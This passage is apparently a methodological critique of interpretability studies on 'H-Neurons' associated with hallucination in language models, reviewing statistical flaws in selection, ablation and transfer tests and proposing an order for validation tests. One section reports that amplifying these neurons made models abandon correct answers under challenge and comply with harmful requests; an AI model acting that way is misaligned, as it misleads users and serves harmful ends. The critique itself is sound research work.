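Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3% on a standard image classifier, against 57.9% for the best competing method. However, their verification step discards every label below the average, and they then recompute the average over the rest. This raises the figure regardless of label quality. If rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, for example, the average would rise from 50% to 75%. Without the verification step, their method scores 72.9%, which is fairer to compare with 57.9%, though it still leaves out the neurons that failed the first filter.

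The activation rate is a form of recall, because it measures how often the neuron responds to pictures that fit the label. A neuron that responds to any fur would pass as a detector of curly coats unless it were also tested on pictures of straight, short and matted coats. The same approach should work for text, with a language model writing some passages that fit the label and others that almost fit it.

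### H-Neurons: the original claims

Gao and colleagues' research on "H-Neurons", which they associate with hallucinations, combines these tests. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Another language model marked the tokens that contained the answer. They measured a neuron's contribution at a token as the length of the vector it added to the layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. They then trained an L1-penalised probe on these contributions to separate the answer tokens of false answers from both the answer tokens of true answers and all other tokens. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

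Gao and colleagues claim that H-Neurons predict hallucinations, cause "over-compliance", and date from before the model's training as an assistant. They support the first claim by showing that H-Neurons almost always predict hallucinations better than the same number of random neurons. They support the third by showing that probes trained on the assistant versions of the models also work on the original versions.

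The evidence for the second claim comes from multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The experiment compared the altered models with unchanged ones but did not scale other neurons as a control. Tripling the activations of other influential neurons might also make a model less careful, so the experiment shows that these neurons can affect compliance but not that they have a special role in it.

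Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that could be suppressed without lowering the model's accuracy on those questions.

### The re-examination

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, using 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that signalled correct answers. On Gemma, nine neurons detected hallucinations on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811. The AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

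They write that this exceeds the original results on the first two collections, but the comparison uses different measures. The original gaps of 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110 are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons, while the new gaps are AUROCs minus 0.5. The original gaps also match the figures for Gemma 3 4B, although the re-examination attributes them to "a different model family". On TriviaQA, the new probe's balanced accuracy was 71.2%, below the original 76.9%. So detection replicates, but there is no sign that it improved.

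Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics. The table shows the first three for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap between bootstrap samples (Jaccard) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
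| Also among the top neurons with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate outside the selected set. (Five neurons appear in two columns, so only 17 of the 22 are distinct.) This would happen if the L1 penalty had picked representatives of larger clusters. But the figure needs a baseline, because randomly chosen neurons might have close correlates just as often. All contributions in a layer are divided by the length of the layer's output, and this alone makes them correlate.

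A Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69 means that two selections of equal size share 62–82% of their neurons. This overlap is far from arbitrary, but too small to support a claim about these particular neurons. The low agreement between L1 and L2 rankings fits the same explanation, but it could also arise because a dense probe with 348,160 weights and at most 2,000 questions produces a noisy ranking.

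### Did suppression do more than a control?

The fourth diagnostic was ablation. Setting the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482. Cavus and colleagues report p < 0.001 and conclude that suppression has an effect "beyond random baselines".

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares suppression with no suppression. The random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 1.0 point is five questions out of 500, and no test compares the two sets of neurons. If the two sets led to different verdicts on 5% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would also be 1.0 point.

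The five random seeds probably reused the same questions, so they add less evidence than they seem to. Accuracy varied by only 0.3–0.4 points between seeds, while it would vary by about 2.2 points between fresh samples of 500 questions. A p-value below 0.001 would be hard to reach with 500 separate questions, since nearly every changed verdict would have to be for the worse. Pooling the five runs as though they were 2,500 separate questions would make that threshold much easier to reach.

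For the medical model on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477 (p = 0.026), while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504. The gap between the two sets is larger here, but it again has no test or error bar.

The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. If these neurons cause false answers, silencing them could make the model refuse to answer more often, but the scoring counted refusals as wrong. The fall could therefore reflect more refusals, more errors or general damage. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which fits damage better than a one-directional effect. None of this tests the original causal claim, which was about over-compliance.

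Vaddi and Vaddi ran their own version of the experiment on three models and six subject areas, using randomly chosen neurons as a control. Zeroing the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.32), and zeroing the random ones changed it by almost nothing. They conclude that the selected neurons can indicate hallucination, but that intervening on them is not an effective way to control it.

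### Shared neurons and transfer

The fifth diagnostic compares selections across collections and models. Four neurons appeared in both the TriviaQA and the BioASQ selection. Cavus and colleagues put the probability of this overlap at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ if each selection were drawn uniformly at random from 348,160 neurons.

Selectors don't pick neurons at random. An L1 penalty favours neurons with large, variable contributions whatever the label, so two selections can overlap even if neither contains neurons related to hallucination. If only 50 neurons were realistic candidates, the probability of four or more shared neurons arising by chance would be about 4%, and with 100 candidates it would be about 0.3%. The overlap may well be real, but the published p-value greatly overstates the evidence. A proper comparison would be to shuffle the labels in both collections, repeat the selection and count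 the shared neurons.

Three neurons appeared in both Gemma's TriviaQA selection and the medical model's BioASQ selection. One model is an adaptation of the other, so this overlap is little evidence about unrelated models.

Probes transferred better than lists of neurons. The TriviaQA probe reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, by contrast, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. The difference may come from the tasks, since the three collections in the re-examination all contain open questions with short answers, while Vaddi and Vaddi also included multiple-choice legal questions, the sentiment of financial news and flaws in code. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a "hallucination", so their probes may have learned what errors look like in a particular kind of task.

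Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated each selection with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. They take this to confirm a genuine signal, but the weaker results in the re-examination were about as low and counted as evidence against localisation.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the detection result holds, that the neurons have a causal effect as a group, and that the selection doesn't identify a unique set. The evidence supports the conclusions about detection and uniqueness, but the causal one remains open until someone tests H-Neurons against matched controls on the behaviours that Gao and colleagues measured.

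### An order for the tests

The cheap tests should come first, because a unit that fails them doesn't need the expensive ones.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the concept, the kinds of negative example, the layers, the selector and k.
2. Divide the labelled documents into a selection set and a test set, and put a second corpus aside.
3. Select the units, then repeat the whole selection on at least 1,000 shuffled sets of labels. If the real best score isn't higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, collect more data or stop.
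4. Run the same selection on copies of the network with random weights. If the concept is a property of words, add a control task and test on words that the selection set doesn't contain.
5. Score the selected units once on the test set, separately for each kind of negative example, and then on the second corpus. Train probes on equally many random units from the same layers for comparison.
6. Repeat the selection on 100 random halves of the selection set. Group units that correlate strongly, and report how often the selector picks each group as well as each unit.
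7. Ablate the units, along with many control sets that match them in layer, number and size of disturbance, and one set made up of their closest correlates. Test the difference between selected and control units, and include a task that has nothing to do with the concept.
8. Write new texts that fit the proposed name and others that narrowly miss it, and check that the units respond only to the first kind.

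Someone who only needs a detector can stop after step 5. Any claim about particular units requires step 6, and any claim that the network uses those units requires step 7.
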